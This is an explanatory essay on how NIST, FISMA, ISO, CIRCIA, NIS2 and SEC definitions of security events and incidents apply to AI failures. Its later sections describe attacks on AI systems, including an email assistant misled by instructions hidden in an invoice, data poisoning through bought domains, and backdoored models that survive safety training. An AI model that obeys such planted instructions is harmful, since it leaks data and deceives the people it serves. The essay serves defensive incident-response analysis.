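# The event and incident definitions of cybersecurity applied to AI failures

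## Events, incidents and the security terms behind them

In cybersecurity, an event is anything observable that happens on a computer system, and an incident is an occurrence that endangers the system or its information, or that breaks the rules for using it. The distinction comes from incident response, the work of finding trouble on an organisation's computers, containing it and repairing the damage. Responders need the distinction because when an incident occurs, staff drop other tasks and start a response plan, and the organisation may have to inform customers or regulators. It is natural to try applying the same terms to failures of artificial intelligence (AI), but they fit some failures far better than others.

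The usual American reference for these terms is Special Publication 800-61 of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a federal agency that writes technical guidelines. *Incident Response Recommendations and Considerations for Cybersecurity Risk Management* (Nelson, Rekhi and colleagues, 2025) is the current version, Revision 3, and replaced a text from August 2012. NIST wrote it to meet its duties under the Federal Information Security Modernization Act of 2014 (FISMA), a law on the security of federal information systems. Private organisations may follow it voluntarily.

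### Events and adverse events

Nelson and colleagues define an event as "any observable occurrence that involves computing assets", which include networks, services and cloud environments. NIST's glossary page for *event* also lists older definitions that cover only systems and networks, so the main change in the 2025 wording is the mention of the cloud. Their examples of events are a user trying to log in, someone installing a software update, and an application responding to a transaction request. The word does not imply that anything went wrong. A chatbot produces an event in this sense whether it answers a question about train times or gives instructions for making a poison.

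An adverse event is an event with a negative consequence, whatever the cause, such as a flood in the server room, a power cut or a malware attack. NIST's *Computer Security Incident Handling Guide* (2012), known as Revision 2, gives system crashes and unauthorised access to sensitive data as examples. Both revisions cover only adverse events that concern security, and Revision 2 explicitly excludes natural disasters and power failures.

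Revision 3 is slightly inconsistent in its use of "adverse". In the main text, Nelson and colleagues tie the word to a negative consequence, but their glossary defines an adverse cybersecurity event as one with a "potentially negative impact". The looser glossary definition suits daily monitoring, where an analyst sees an odd log entry long before anyone knows whether the organisation has been harmed.

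### Confidentiality, integrity and availability

The definition of an incident depends largely on three security properties. Congress defined all three, along with the term "incident", in section 3552 of title 44 of the U.S. Code, *Definitions* (2020).

Confidentiality means preserving authorised restrictions on who may see information, including personal and proprietary information. A stranger who reads a company's salary file breaches confidentiality. Integrity means guarding information against improper modification or destruction. It also covers authenticity (the information comes from its apparent source) and nonrepudiation (the sender cannot deny having sent it). A fraudster who changes the bank account number in a supplier's record damages integrity, even if no secret leaks. Availability means timely and reliable access to information and the ability to use it. A hospital that cannot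 open its appointment system for a morning has lost availability.

Two features of this wording matter for AI. First, confidentiality depends on "authorized" restrictions and integrity on "improper" changes, so even a pure compromise presupposes a rule about who may read or alter the information. Second, integrity concerns alteration, and information can be false without having been altered. If a clerk enters a wrong birth date in good faith and the database stores it unchanged, the record has kept its integrity on the ordinary reading.

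### The incident definition, part by part

Nelson and colleagues copied their definition of a cybersecurity incident from FISMA. In the U.S. Code it consists of two subparagraphs with an "or" between them:

- Subparagraph (A) covers an occurrence that "actually or imminently jeopardizes, without lawful authority," any of the three security properties, whether of information or of an information system.
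- Subparagraph (B) covers an occurrence that amounts to "a violation or imminent threat of violation" of a law, a security policy, a security procedure or an acceptable use policy, meaning the operator's rules on what users may do with a system.

An occurrence is an incident if it meets either subparagraph (A), here called the *compromise test*, or subparagraph (B), the *policy test*. Congress did not include a *harm test*, which would count an occurrence as an incident only if it led to harm or, in wider versions, could have.

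**"Jeopardizes"** means puts in danger, which is less than damaging. In one example from Nelson and colleagues, an attacker obtains administrative credentials at a company that provides software as an online service, which puts its customers' data at risk. The theft of the credentials counts as an incident even if the attacker never copies any files.

The words "actually or imminently" set how close the danger must be. It is actual when an intruder already holds the credentials, and imminent when that is about to happen. Congress did not define imminence. The closest explanation is a footnote in Revision 2, where NIST described an "imminent threat of violation" as a situation in which the organisation has "a factual basis for believing that a specific incident is about to occur". Its example is a vendor's bulletin about new malware spreading rapidly across the internet. If the same reading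 applies to the statute, general unease about a weak system would not be enough.

The word "imminently" matters in the federal definition. NIST's online glossary also lists a definition from another federal standard, FIPS 200, which counts anything that "actually or potentially" jeopardises confidentiality, integrity or availability. Almost any unrepaired software flaw meets that definition. The glossary even attributes one "potentially" wording to section 3552, although the codified text has "imminently", so it is worth checking which version a quotation uses.

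The phrase "without lawful authority" excludes dangers that someone had the right to create. A firm may hire testers to break into its own network, and an administrator may take a mail server offline for repairs. Both put a security property at risk, but neither is a compromise in the statutory sense.

The phrase applies only to subparagraph (A). This is easy to miss in Revision 3, which gives the whole definition as one sentence with a semicolon in the middle, and easier to miss in a variant under NIST's *Computer Security Incident*, which has no semicolon. The layout of the U.S. Code makes it clear, because the words are inside (A) and (B) has no equivalent. An authorised user with a valid login can therefore cause an incident by breaking the rules. Revision 2 had a category for this, "improper usage", which NIST illustrated with a user who installs file-sharing software and thereby loses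 sensitive data. An earlier bulletin by NIST (2008) listed "inappropriate usage" among the types of incident. The same applies to AI services, where a person who misuses a chatbot is often a customer with an ordinary account.

**Law, policies and procedures.** In subparagraph (B), the word "security" comes before "policies" and "procedures", but not before "law" or "acceptable use policies". Read literally, this makes any breach of an operator's usage rules an incident, even if the rule has nothing to do with protecting a system. The definition is in a part of the code about information security, which supports a narrower reading, but the text does not settle which is right. The choice matters little for an ordinary office network, where most usage rules protect the network or the employer, but it matters a lot for AI companies, which write usage rules about weapons, fraud and medical advice.

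### Two other wordings

Revision 2 of NIST's guide, published in 2012, defined an incident as a violation, or an imminent threat of violation, of computer security policies, acceptable use policies or standard security practices. The definition did not mention confidentiality, integrity or availability. A break-in still counted because any sensible security policy forbids it. Under this definition, an organisation with few policies would have fewer incidents than one with thorough policies that suffered identical attacks, although the reference to standard practices fills some of the gaps. Revision 3 adopted FISMA's 2014 wording, which includes a compromise test that can apply even where no policy has been written.

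The main international standard is ISO/IEC 27035-1, *Information technology — Information security incident management* (2023), published jointly by two international standards bodies. It defines an information security event as an "occurrence indicating a possible breach of information security or failure of controls", which is much narrower than NIST's definition. A routine login counts as an event under NIST's definition but not under this one, because it gives no sign of a breach. The standard defines an incident as one or more related and identified events that "can harm an organization's assets or compromise its operations".

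The definition uses the verb "can", so it applies the wider form of the harm test, in which the harm need not have happened. It covers only harm to the organisation. If the organisation's system injures a member of the public, the definition does not cover the injury unless it also threatens the organisation's assets or operations. Definitions written for AI tend to cover harm to people and property in general, and the shared word "harm" can hide this difference.

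ISO/IEC are also more explicit about causes. An incident may be deliberate, accidental or environmental, and their examples include human error, fire and flood. A company that follows the ISO/IEC standard can therefore treat a flooded server room as an incident, while a team working from Revision 2 would have treated it as outside the guide's scope.

### Why an incident is not simply a worse adverse event

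Nelson and colleagues recommend that organisations declare incidents "when adverse events meet the defined incident criteria". This makes events, adverse events and incidents look like three levels on a single scale of increasing seriousness.

"Adverse" describes consequences, while "incident" describes jeopardy or a violation. If an administrator shuts down the mail server for repairs, with permission and according to procedure, and the sales team misses a deadline as a result, the shutdown has a negative consequence but is not an incident. If an employee writes a password on a shared whiteboard, against company policy, and wipes it off before anyone uses it, there is no bad consequence, but the act still meets the policy test for an incident. Incidents are therefore a subset of adverse events only if "adverse" has the looser sense of Revision 3's glossary, which includes potential impact.

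In Revision 2, NIST observed that a server crash can have causes other than a security incident, such as human error. This followed from the definition at the time, since an honest mistake need not violate any policy. Under the FISMA wording, it is less clear whether an accident counts as an incident. A crash takes away availability regardless of who caused it, and it happens without "lawful authority". One could argue that this phrase presupposes a person acting without permission, and that a crash is not an act. Revision 3 does not settle this, and the same question arises for any AI system that fails without being attacked.

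The examples in Revision 3 do little to settle whether an incident requires an attacker. Nelson and colleagues give seven, each describing something an attacker does: flooding a service with connection requests, stealing administrative credentials, shutting down industrial machinery, deploying ransomware, phishing for accounts, exploiting a new flaw in network equipment, and tampering with a vendor's software. But the definition refers only to "an occurrence", and the glossary entry for "vulnerability" covers weaknesses that an actor or event may "intentionally exploit or accidentally trigger", with a security incident as a possible result. Revision 2 also included an example without an attacker, in which a user exposes sensitive information through a file-sharing service. The seven examples probably reflect what response teams spend most of their time on, so they are weak grounds for requiring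 an attacker when Congress did not.

### From log entries to a declared incident

Suppose a company's systems record 40,000 login attempts in one day. Each attempt is an event and leaves a line in a log, which makes the log too long for a person to read. Nelson and colleagues recommend that organisations monitor login attempts for attacks on passwords and other credentials, and use software to reduce large sets of events to a number that people can examine.

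In this case the software picks out three accounts. A manager just back from leave typed an old password eleven times. A salesman signed in from a hotel abroad. Shortly after two in the morning, someone at an address new to the company's systems tried sixty wrong passwords on a payroll clerk's account, then signed in with the sixty-first.

All three patterns are potentially adverse events, but no one has yet established that any of them is an incident. NIST listed repeated failed logins from an unfamiliar remote system as an "indicator", a sign that an incident may have occurred or be under way, and cautioned that even an accurate indicator does not prove that there was an incident. So the analyst compares the alerts with other records. The leave calendar explains the manager's pattern, and a travel booking explains the salesman's. The clerk says she was asleep, but the file server's log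 shows that her account opened the salary records at 2.20.

Someone without lawful authority has read restricted information, so the occurrence meets the compromise test because confidentiality was lost. It also meets the policy test, because the company forbids anyone to use another person's account. The analyst checks the facts against the company's written criteria and declares an incident, which starts the response plan. The incident began during the night, hours before the declaration. The analyst doesn't need to know whether the clerk or the company lost money to declare an incident, though that affects the incident's severity and who must receive a report.

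The sixty wrong guesses were arguably an incident under the policy test even before the sixty-first succeeded, because a sustained attempt to guess a password looks like an imminent threat of violation. But a company that faces thousands of such guesses every day would overwhelm its response team if it declared an incident for each. NIST conceded in Revision 2 that the decision is sometimes a matter of judgment, and advised each organisation to write its own definition of the term. Revision 3 likewise leaves the working criteria to the organisation. Two competent teams that start from the federal definition can therefore disagree about which events are incidents.

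### The AI terms and the question they raise

NIST has begun to consider how AI changes cybersecurity incidents. In *800-61 and potential updates for AI cybersecurity incidents*, a short set of slides from May 2026, Nelson (2026) distinguished three roles that AI can play in an incident. AI can be the victim or target; a deceiver, which writes more convincing phishing messages for an attacker or serves as a decoy for a defender; or a force-multiplier, which carries out an attacker's campaign or helps a defender detect intrusions. The slides are non-binding working notes. Each role is part of a conflict between an attacker and a defender, and none describes an AI system that goes wrong on its own.

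The cases that fit less neatly require four more terms, all concerning models, the trained programs inside chatbots and similar products. A guardrail is a restriction, trained into a model or added around it, that is meant to stop the model from fulfilling certain requests. A jailbreak is user input that gets a model to produce what its guardrails should block. Prompt injection means instructions planted in material a model reads, such as an email or a web page, that redirect the model against the wishes of its user or operator. An AI agent is a model with tools that let it run code, send messages or change files over many steps without a person approving each one.

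Should an AI failure count as an incident because it compromised a system, broke a rule or hurt someone? These compromise, policy and harm tests can give different results. For example, a jailbreak may break the operator's rules while every file on the system stays secret, unaltered and available. A chatbot may also recommend a dangerous dose of a medicine to someone who asked an innocent question, even though there was no attacker and the user broke no rule.

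## Why a security incident needs no harm

Congress left harm out of the federal definition of an incident, but response teams still consider harm when they assess an incident's severity. When a new report comes in, Nelson and colleagues advise staff to verify first that an incident has occurred, and only then to estimate how severe it is and how urgently they must respond. Staff revise these estimates as they learn more.

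Nelson and colleagues also want analysts to estimate the impact and scope of adverse events before anyone declares an incident, because a rough estimate helps them choose which alert to open first. But an event can still be an incident if its estimated impact is zero.

### How responders rate impact

In Revision 2 of its guide, NIST set out three factors for deciding which incidents to handle first.

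| Factor | What it measures | Ratings |
|---|---|---|
| Functional impact | Effect on the organisation's ability to provide its services | None; low (all critical services continue, less efficiently); medium (some users lose a critical service); high (no user can get some critical services) |
| Information impact | What happened to the organisation's information | None; privacy breach (someone took or viewed sensitive personal data); proprietary breach (the same for business information); integrity loss (someone changed or deleted sensitive information) |
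| Recoverability | Time and resources that recovery will take | Regular (predictable, with existing staff and equipment); supplemented (predictable, with extra resources); extended (unpredictable, with outside help); not recoverable |

The first two factors include a rating of "none", which would be useless if every incident had to cause damage. The last rating for recoverability covers cases such as stolen data posted publicly, which no repair to the system can make secret again.

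Handlers also consider likely future harm when they use these ratings. Healthcare Compliance Pros' *Handling Security Incidents*, a guide that repeats NIST's factors for healthcare organisations, describes functional impact as the "current and likely future negative impact to business functions". An intruder who has just reached a hospital's network may not have disrupted anything yet, but the incident can deserve a high priority because of what the intruder could do next.

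Nelson and colleagues kept the three factors in Revision 3, with information impact renamed "data impact", and suggested three more: how critical the affected asset is, what stage the attacker's activity has reached, and what kind of attacker is involved. None of the additions measures damage already done. US-CERT, formerly the federal government's computer emergency team, published a similar calculator, the *NCISS Incident Scoring Demo*. The user picks an option in each category, including functional impact, and the tool combines the choices into a score. US-CERT recommended that organisations change the options and values to suit their own risks, so two organisations can agree that an event is an incident but score it differently.

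### Reasons for leaving harm out of the first stage

Damage from an intrusion often stays hidden. An intruder who copies a customer database leaves the original in place and working. The customers may suffer fraud months later, or never, and may not connect it with the company that lost their details. Nelson and colleagues call estimating an incident's magnitude "one of the most challenging aspects of incident response". If the definition required harm, the response team would have to make that estimate at the start, when it knows least.

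An operator can also observe a compromise or a violation more easily than harm. Its logs record who signed in, which files the account opened and which settings changed. Harm tends to happen elsewhere, for example in a customer's bank account, and the operator learns of it only if somebody complains. Even then, someone has to show that the intrusion caused the loss.

The most practical reason is that a quick response can prevent the harm. Nelson and colleagues urge organisations to look for incidents early, because the signs may be more obvious later in an attack, when its impact and scope may be much larger. NIST had argued in Revision 2 that recognising attacks early is key to preventing later compromises. If an incident required harm, a team that expelled every intruder in time would have no incidents on record. Its records would look the same as those of a team that nobody had attacked,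 and it would have no obvious reason to investigate how the intruders got in.

Separate stages also keep the records stable. Suppose a company closes a case in March as harmless, then finds the stolen files on a criminal forum in June. It raises the severity rating, but the occurrence was already an incident in March, and the evidence collected then is still on file. Under a harm test, the occurrence would be classified as an incident only in June, possibly after the company had deleted the logs.

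These reasons all assume that a compromise is a good early sign of harm. That is usually true of a company network, where an intruder who can reach the files can nearly always hurt somebody. It is less obvious when the broken rule protects neither data nor a service.

### A stolen administrator password that nobody uses

Nelson and colleagues give an example of stolen administrative credentials at a software provider. Suppose the provider sells payroll software to 300 employers. A fake login page captures the password of an administrator who can open every client's records, and the account has no second login step. Nine days later, a researcher finds the password in a list for sale and alerts the company.

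At this point nobody at the company knows whether anyone has used the stolen password, but this does not delay the first stage. The theft meets the compromise test because whoever holds the password could read salaries, alter bank details or delete records.

At the second stage, the ratings for present damage are low. The functional impact is "none" because the software works normally. The information impact is also "none" as far as anyone knows, and recovery is "regular" because the company's own staff can replace a password in minutes. But the account is among the most critical the company has, and if a criminal signs in, the likely future impact is very large, so the team treats the case as urgent. It disables the account, ends any open sessions and searches nine days of logs for logins from unfamiliar addresses, new accounts and bulk downloads. It finds none, lowers the rating and closes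 the case.

The company searched for use of the stolen password because it had declared an incident, and it found that nobody had used it. If an incident required harm, the company would have needed evidence of damage before it could start looking for damage. That requirement might also have been impossible to apply. If the company had kept its logs for only seven days, it would have had no record of the first two days after the theft, and no one could have established whether the theft had caused harm.

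The stolen password in the example fits NIST's table badly. A password is information, so a strict reader could deny that the information impact was "none". But no other category clearly fits, because a password is not obviously personal data or proprietary information, and nobody changed or deleted anything. Revision 3 handles the case better because its factor for the stage of the attacker's activity can record that the attacker had obtained access but had not yet used it.

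### Where harm returns: the duty to report

An organisation can declare as many incidents as it likes internally. Reporting one to a regulator takes more work, and regulators have limited time to read reports, so reporting laws set a higher threshold. That threshold usually depends on consequences, though laws differ on whether the consequences must have happened and on who must suffer them.

The US Cyber Incident Reporting for Critical Infrastructure Act of 2022 (CIRCIA) will require companies in sectors such as energy, healthcare and finance to report to the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), but the duty is not yet in force. CISA published its proposed rule, *Cyber Incident Reporting for Critical Infrastructure Act (CIRCIA) Reporting Requirements*, in April 2024 and held town halls in June 2026 to gather more comments (Fein, Skeath and Leslie, *CISA Town Halls Signal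 Key Cyber Rule Changes Ahead*, 2026). It sent the final rule to the White House for review on 1 October 2026, and the review was still open on 11 November, according to MeriTalk's *CISA Updates Cyber Incident Reporting Form* (2026). National Law Review's *CIRCIA Final Rule Nears Completion* (2026) gives early 2027 as the expected effective date. Until CISA publishes the final text, the 2024 proposal is the best guide to the rule's wording, which may change.

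CISA proposed to define a cyber incident as an occurrence that "actually jeopardizes, without lawful authority," an information system or the confidentiality, integrity or availability of the information on it. This is the federal compromise test without the word "imminently", and CISA left out the policy test altogether. A company must report only a "substantial" cyber incident, meaning one that "leads to" at least one of the listed results:

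- "a substantial loss of confidentiality, integrity, or availability" of the company's system or network;
- a serious impact on the safety and resiliency of its operations;
- a disruption of its ability to do business or deliver goods and services;
- unauthorised access that came through a compromised supplier, such as a cloud provider.

Jenner & Block's *CISA Announces Proposed Cyber Incident Reporting Rule* notes that the cause of the incident makes no difference. The words "leads to" mean that one of the listed results must have occurred, but only some of those results are harm in the everyday sense. A large loss of confidentiality qualifies even if no one misuses the data, and so does access through a compromised supplier. The company would have to report an incident within 72 hours of reasonably believing it had occurred, and a ransom payment within 24 hours of making it.

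The European Union's main cybersecurity law, Directive (EU) 2022/2555 (NIS2), defines an incident as an event "compromising" the availability, authenticity, integrity or confidentiality of data or of the services that depend on network and information systems. Companies must report a "significant incident", with a first warning due within 24 hours. An incident is significant if it "has caused or is capable of causing severe operational disruption of the services" or financial loss for the company. It is also significant if it has affected, or could affect, other people or organisations by causing "considerable material or non-material damage". The words "capable of causing" make this threshold wider than CISA's, since a company may have to report before any damage has occurred.

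The directive also defines a "near miss" as an event that "could have compromised" data or services but "was successfully prevented from materialising or that did not materialise". Companies may report near misses voluntarily. A near miss must avoid the compromise itself, so an intrusion that succeeded but hurt no one is an incident under NIS2, although many people would call it a near miss. Some NIS2 near misses would be full incidents under the US federal definition, which also covers imminent jeopardy.

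In 2023, the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates companies that sell shares to the public, adopted a rule on disclosing cybersecurity incidents. The rule defines an incident as an unauthorised occurrence that "jeopardizes" the confidentiality, integrity or availability of a company's systems or information, which is close to the compromise test. A company must disclose an incident within four business days of determining it "to be material", and must describe the incident's "material impact or reasonably likely material impact" on the company. The Supreme Court treats information as material if there is "a substantial likelihood that a reasonable shareholder would consider it important". The disclosure duty will continue alongside CIRCIA, according to Mondaq's *Looming Incident Reporting Mandates*.

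CISA's threshold protects the operation of critical infrastructure, the EU's protects the company and everyone it serves, and the SEC's protects investors. A leak of forty patients' psychiatric records could cause each patient considerable damage but be immaterial to the shareholders of a large insurer. Because all three regulators count a compromise of security as an incident, they can set different thresholds and still agree that the leak was one.

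The payroll company's stolen password would probably fall below all three reporting thresholds. CISA's proposal requires a result, and the theft had none. In its commentary, CISA said that the theft of one user's credential is unlikely to be a substantial incident if another safeguard, such as a second login step, keeps the thief out. The payroll company had no such safeguard and was lucky. Under NIS2 the theft looks most like a near miss, although on day nine, with the logs still unread, a cautious lawyer might have treated it as capable of causing severe disruption. Shareholders would be unlikely to care about an unused password. The company would still have been right to treat the theft as an incident on the day it found out.

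### Incidents and breaches in Verizon's counts

The separation also affects statistics. The *2026 Data Breach Investigations Report*, a yearly study by the telecommunications company Verizon, defines an incident as any security event that "compromises the integrity, confidentiality or availability of an information asset". A breach is an incident with "confirmed disclosure" of data to an unauthorised party, so potential exposure is not enough. The report uses data from October 2024 to November 2025, supplied by almost a hundred contributors, including forensic firms, police forces and insurers. It covers more than 31,000 incidents, of which more than 22,000, or roughly seven in ten, were breaches.

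A breach is an incident in which data is confirmed to have been disclosed, and it need not be worse than other incidents. Verizon gives the example of an attack that floods a website with traffic until it stops responding. Such an attack rarely discloses data, so it is usually not a breach, but Verizon says this does not make it less serious. A confirmed disclosure may also never hurt the people whose data it involves, so neither the number of incidents nor the number of breaches measures harm.

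The share of incidents that are breaches varies widely between industries:

| Industry | Incidents | Breaches | Breaches as a share of incidents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finance and insurance | 3,809 | 1,300 | 34% |
| Manufacturing | 3,627 | 2,713 | 75% |
| Healthcare | 1,492 | 1,438 | 96% |
| Education | 1,302 | 1,252 | 96% |

Verizon cautions that reporting rules and sample sizes influence the differences between industries, so its figures don't establish that attackers almost always get data when they reach a hospital's systems and usually fail when they reach a bank's. Hospitals often have a legal duty to report disclosures of patient data, and people outside the hospital are less likely to learn of a compromise without a disclosure. The 96% may therefore partly reflect what hospitals must report. A record that admitted only harmful occurrences would be even more skewed, because nobody could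 use it to work out how often a compromise leads to harm.

### The objection that an incident should affect the business

Some security practitioners think the two-stage design counts too many events as incidents. Miessler (2015), in *The Difference Between Events, Alerts, and Incidents*, called NIST's definition "impractically broad". Revision 2, which was current at the time, based its definition on policy violations, and he argued that most organisations have far too many violations to treat each as an incident. His own definition requires an event to damage confidentiality, integrity or availability "in a way that impacts the business". As a practical check, he proposed that every incident should trigger a response, and that an organisation with thousands or millions of incidents a day or week, too many to respond to, should narrow its definition.

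Defenders of the broad definition usually reply that severity ratings already solve this problem. A team can rate a trivial incident as low severity, let software reset the password, and do nothing further. Nelson and colleagues advise against handling incidents in order of arrival because resources are limited. On this view, a narrower definition would save little more effort and would exclude cases in which an early response prevents the damage.

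Miessler's own examples support part of this reply. The first incident on his list is an attacker posting company credentials online, which resembles the payroll case and may not have harmed the business yet. In a note he adds, half-jokingly, that a disruption of business could also mean that the people running it have lost their sanity and are demanding answers. If "impact" includes that, his test excludes few real compromises.

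His point about numbers is harder to answer. Rating incidents takes work too, so a wide definition can cause some of the harm that early detection is meant to prevent. Someone has to check each report and estimate its severity, and Nelson and colleagues also recommend recording each incident's status, a summary, the related indicators and the next steps. If a company declares 200 minor violations a day and each takes ten minutes, the paperwork takes more than 33 hours, about a full working day for four analysts, before anyone repairs anything. NIST warned in Revision 2 that high volumes of incidents could overwhelm a team, delay recovery and make the damage worse.

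Even with the "substantial" threshold in CISA's proposed reporting rule, commenters feared that the definition would flood the agency with low-impact reports, according to *CISA Reopens Comment Opportunity on Cyber Incident Reporting Requirements*. CISA expects the rule to cover 300,000 to 350,000 companies and produce about 25,000 reports a year, or roughly one for every twelve to fourteen companies, according to Bass, Berry & Sims' *CISA Publishes Proposed Rule for Cyber Reporting*.

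The objection is much stronger against the policy test than against the compromise test. Real compromises are fairly rare in a well-run organisation, and each deserves at least a brief look, but rule-breaking is routine. Verizon found that 67% of the people using AI services on company devices did so through non-company accounts. In one of its datasets, software that monitors for company data leaving the network flagged 858,440 events involving generative AI tools. The most common type of data in these events was source code, so some of them may have exposed valuable secrets, but a company that declared an incident for every event would have little time to identify the ones that did.

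Severity ratings alone cannot solve a problem of that size, because much of the work comes before the rating. The organisation has to filter earlier, when it decides which events are incidents. It can write its criteria so that a policy breach counts as an incident only if it exposes restricted data or weakens a security control, and leave other breaches in the log as events. This narrows the policy test without requiring that anyone was hurt.

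## Attacks that compromise an AI system

In January 2025 the Joint Cyber Defense Collaborative (JCDC), through which CISA works with private companies, published a playbook that defines an "AI cybersecurity incident". *AI Incident Management* (Raunak and Cihon, 2026), a set of slides for a NIST workshop in May 2026, adopted this as a working definition. The federal government's AI Action Plan had asked NIST to help bring AI into the standards and practices of incident response teams. NIST plans to update its cybersecurity guidance for attacks on AI, and the working definition determines which incidents the update would cover.

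### The compromise test, rewritten for AI

The JCDC took most of its wording from FISMA.

| Element | FISMA | JCDC playbook, as NIST quotes it |
|---|---|---|
| Danger required | "actually or imminently jeopardizes" | The same words |
| Exception for authorised acts | "without lawful authority" | The same words |
| Security properties | Confidentiality, integrity, availability | The same three |
| What the test protects | "information or an information system" | "the AI system", any other system "enabled and/or created by" it, and information "stored on any of these systems" |
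| Policy test | Included | Absent |

A hospital's appointment system that relies on a model to sort requests is "enabled" by AI, and an online shop whose code an AI tool wrote is "created" by it. FISMA already protects any information system, including these two, so the extra words only determine which incidents get the AI label. Read literally, they apply the label very broadly. If a thief guesses the shop's administrator password two years after the tool wrote the code, that is an AI cybersecurity incident, even though AI played no part in the theft. The JCDC probably had in mind attacks that start in an AI system and spread to whatever depends on it.

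The JCDC's wording is narrower than FISMA's in one respect, because it covers only information "stored on" the listed systems, while FISMA's covers "information" without qualification. A chatbot's answer may appear on a screen and never be saved, so it is unclear whether the JCDC's wording covers it.

The lack of a policy test in the JCDC's definition makes a bigger difference. The definition excludes cases where a customer breaks a chatbot's usage rules without endangering any system or information. It also excludes an attacker's use of AI to write more convincing phishing messages, since Nelson placed AI as a victim or target within the working definition, but not AI as a "deceiver".

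Raunak and Cihon also narrow the definition slightly when they present it. The JCDC's text refers to "an occurrence", which could include an accident, but their heading is "AI Under Attack" and they summarise the category as "adversarial compromise". Their examples are all attacks or compromises: adversarial inputs such as prompt injection, model theft, data poisoning, extraction of private training data, compromised suppliers, and break-ins to the computers that run a model. They put malfunctions in a separate category, "AI-induced incidents".

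### Weights, data, context, outputs and service

To apply the definition, a response team has to know what confidentiality, integrity and availability mean for a model. NIST's catalogue of attacks, *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), helps because it sorts attacks mainly by the security property the attacker wants to violate. It uses "privacy" where most security specialists use "confidentiality", as is customary in its field.

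The table below applies the three properties to five parts of an AI system. Weights are the numbers a model learns in training, which determine how it responds. The context is everything the model reads while producing an answer, including the operator's standing instructions (the system prompt), the user's messages and any documents the software retrieves.

| Part | Loss of confidentiality | Loss of integrity | Loss of availability |
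|---|---|---|---|
| Weights | A thief copies them | An intruder alters them | An intruder deletes or encrypts them |
| Training data | An outsider reads it or works out whose records it contains | An attacker adds or changes examples | An intruder deletes or encrypts it |
| Context | A user extracts the system prompt or someone else's documents | An attacker plants instructions in it (disputed) | An attacker blocks the sources it draws on |
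| Outputs | An outsider reads private answers | An attacker changes an answer in transit, or steers the model to a false one (disputed) | An attacker prevents answers from reaching users |
| Service | An intruder reads the usage logs | An intruder changes the code or settings | An attacker overloads it |

**Model theft** takes two forms. A thief with access to a server can copy the weights, which is a clear loss of confidentiality. A competitor can instead send the model many questions and train a second model on the answers. Vassilev and colleagues cite research showing that this cannot produce an exact copy, though it can produce a model that performs about as well at the same task. They also describe research in which queries to commercial language models revealed previously unknown details of the models' structure.

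The second form, copying a model by collecting its answers, is harder to classify because the person asking the questions is often a paying customer who is allowed to ask them. It is a loss of confidentiality only if the model's abilities count as information that the owner has restricted. This matters less under FISMA, because a company whose usage rules forbid copying can rely on the policy test. The JCDC's definition has no policy test. Raunak and Cihon list model theft as an AI cybersecurity incident, but they list distillation (training one model on another's answers) as misuse when the aim is an uncensored copy.

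**Membership inference** is an attack that reveals whether a particular person's record was in a model's training data. If a clinic trained the model on the records of its HIV patients, an attacker who learns that a man's record was included also learns his diagnosis. This is a loss of confidentiality because the diagnosis is restricted personal information, even though the attacker never opened a file.

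The attacker usually learns a probability, however, and neither definition sets a threshold for how much an outsider must learn. The amount an attacker can learn varies widely even under differential privacy, a mathematical guarantee that developers can build into training. The guarantee limits how much more likely any given result can be with one dataset than with another that differs in one person's record. The limit is a factor of *e*^ε, where the developer chooses ε. With ε at 0.1, the factor is about 1.1, so an attacker learns very little about any individual. The 2020 US census release used an ε of 19.61, according to Vassilev and colleagues, which gives a factor of about 330 million. This is the worst case, and the actual leak may be far smaller, but it is hard to measure. A response team that suspects membership inference may therefore be unable to tell how much information has leaked.

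**Data poisoning** means adding or changing training examples so that the model learns something the attacker wants. If an intruder edits the developer's dataset, the dataset loses integrity in the ordinary sense. But developers of large models collect much of their data from the public internet, and an attacker can poison that data without breaking into anything. Some publishers distribute a dataset as a list of web addresses, and Vassilev and colleagues describe how an attacker could buy some of those domains and replace the pages. The attacker has the right to change pages on domains they own, and the developer stores those pages accurately, so the improper change is to the dataset as the publisher intended it. Publishers can guard against this by issuing a digital fingerprint of each page for downloaders to check, but a fingerprint doesn't help if the page was already malicious when the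 publisher listed it.

Poisoning can also be a loss of availability if it makes the model too inaccurate to use. *Position*, a paper on reporting attacks on AI (Bieringer, Mc Gregor and colleagues, 2024), accepts either classification in that case.

**Supply-chain compromise** describes a route into a system, so its classification depends on what the attacker does after getting in. For example, a company might download a free model with a hidden backdoor, meaning behaviour that appears only when the input contains a certain trigger. The attacker compromised the integrity of the weights before the company received them. Vassilev and colleagues report that such backdoors can survive further training, including safety training.

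**Denial of service** fits the definition most easily. An attacker may send more requests than a service can handle, or requests that each take an unusual amount of computation. Either way, the service loses availability because legitimate users cannot get answers.

### Whether integrity covers a model's behaviour

Section 3552 defines integrity in terms of information being modified or destroyed. The compromise test also applies the word to systems, but Congress did not explain what it means for a system to lose its integrity. On a narrow reading, this happens only when someone changes the system's stored data, code or weights. On a broad reading, it also happens when someone without authority makes the system behave in a way its operator did not intend.

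Prompt injection shows why the choice matters. Suppose an accounts department uses an AI assistant to read its email, and a supplier sends an invoice with hidden instructions for the assistant. Vassilev and colleagues explain that the attack can work because a language model receives data and instructions through the same channel. They compare prompt injection to SQL injection, a decades-old flaw in which a database runs commands that an attacker typed into a form.

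| What the assistant does | Narrow reading | Broad reading |
|---|---|---|
| Emails the salary file to the supplier | Incident: confidentiality | Incident: confidentiality and integrity |
| Changes bank details in the company's records | Incident: integrity | Incident: integrity |
| Tells the accountant that a manager has approved the invoice | No incident | Incident: integrity |
| Ignores the instructions | No incident unless danger was imminent | No incident unless danger was imminent |

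The first two rows are incidents whichever reading is used. The test requires only jeopardy, so the team does not have to wait for the salary file to leave before calling it an incident. The file is already in danger if the assistant has access to it and has begun to follow a stranger's instructions.

The third row is the difficult one because the weights and the software are unchanged, and the email is exactly as the supplier wrote it. The assistant was supposed to read incoming email, so the email's text belonged in its context, and the problem is that the assistant obeyed it. That makes it hard to cover this case under the narrow reading by arguing that the supplier tampered with the context, even though the context is also information.

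Vassilev and colleagues take the broad reading, defining an integrity violation as an attack that forces a system "to misperform against its intended objectives" and produce what the attacker wants. They list prompt injection as an attack that can violate integrity, availability or privacy. They use the term for a user's own manipulative input as well, and call instructions planted in other material "indirect" prompt injection. They use a fourth category, misuse, for cases where the user aims to get around restrictions on what a model may produce.

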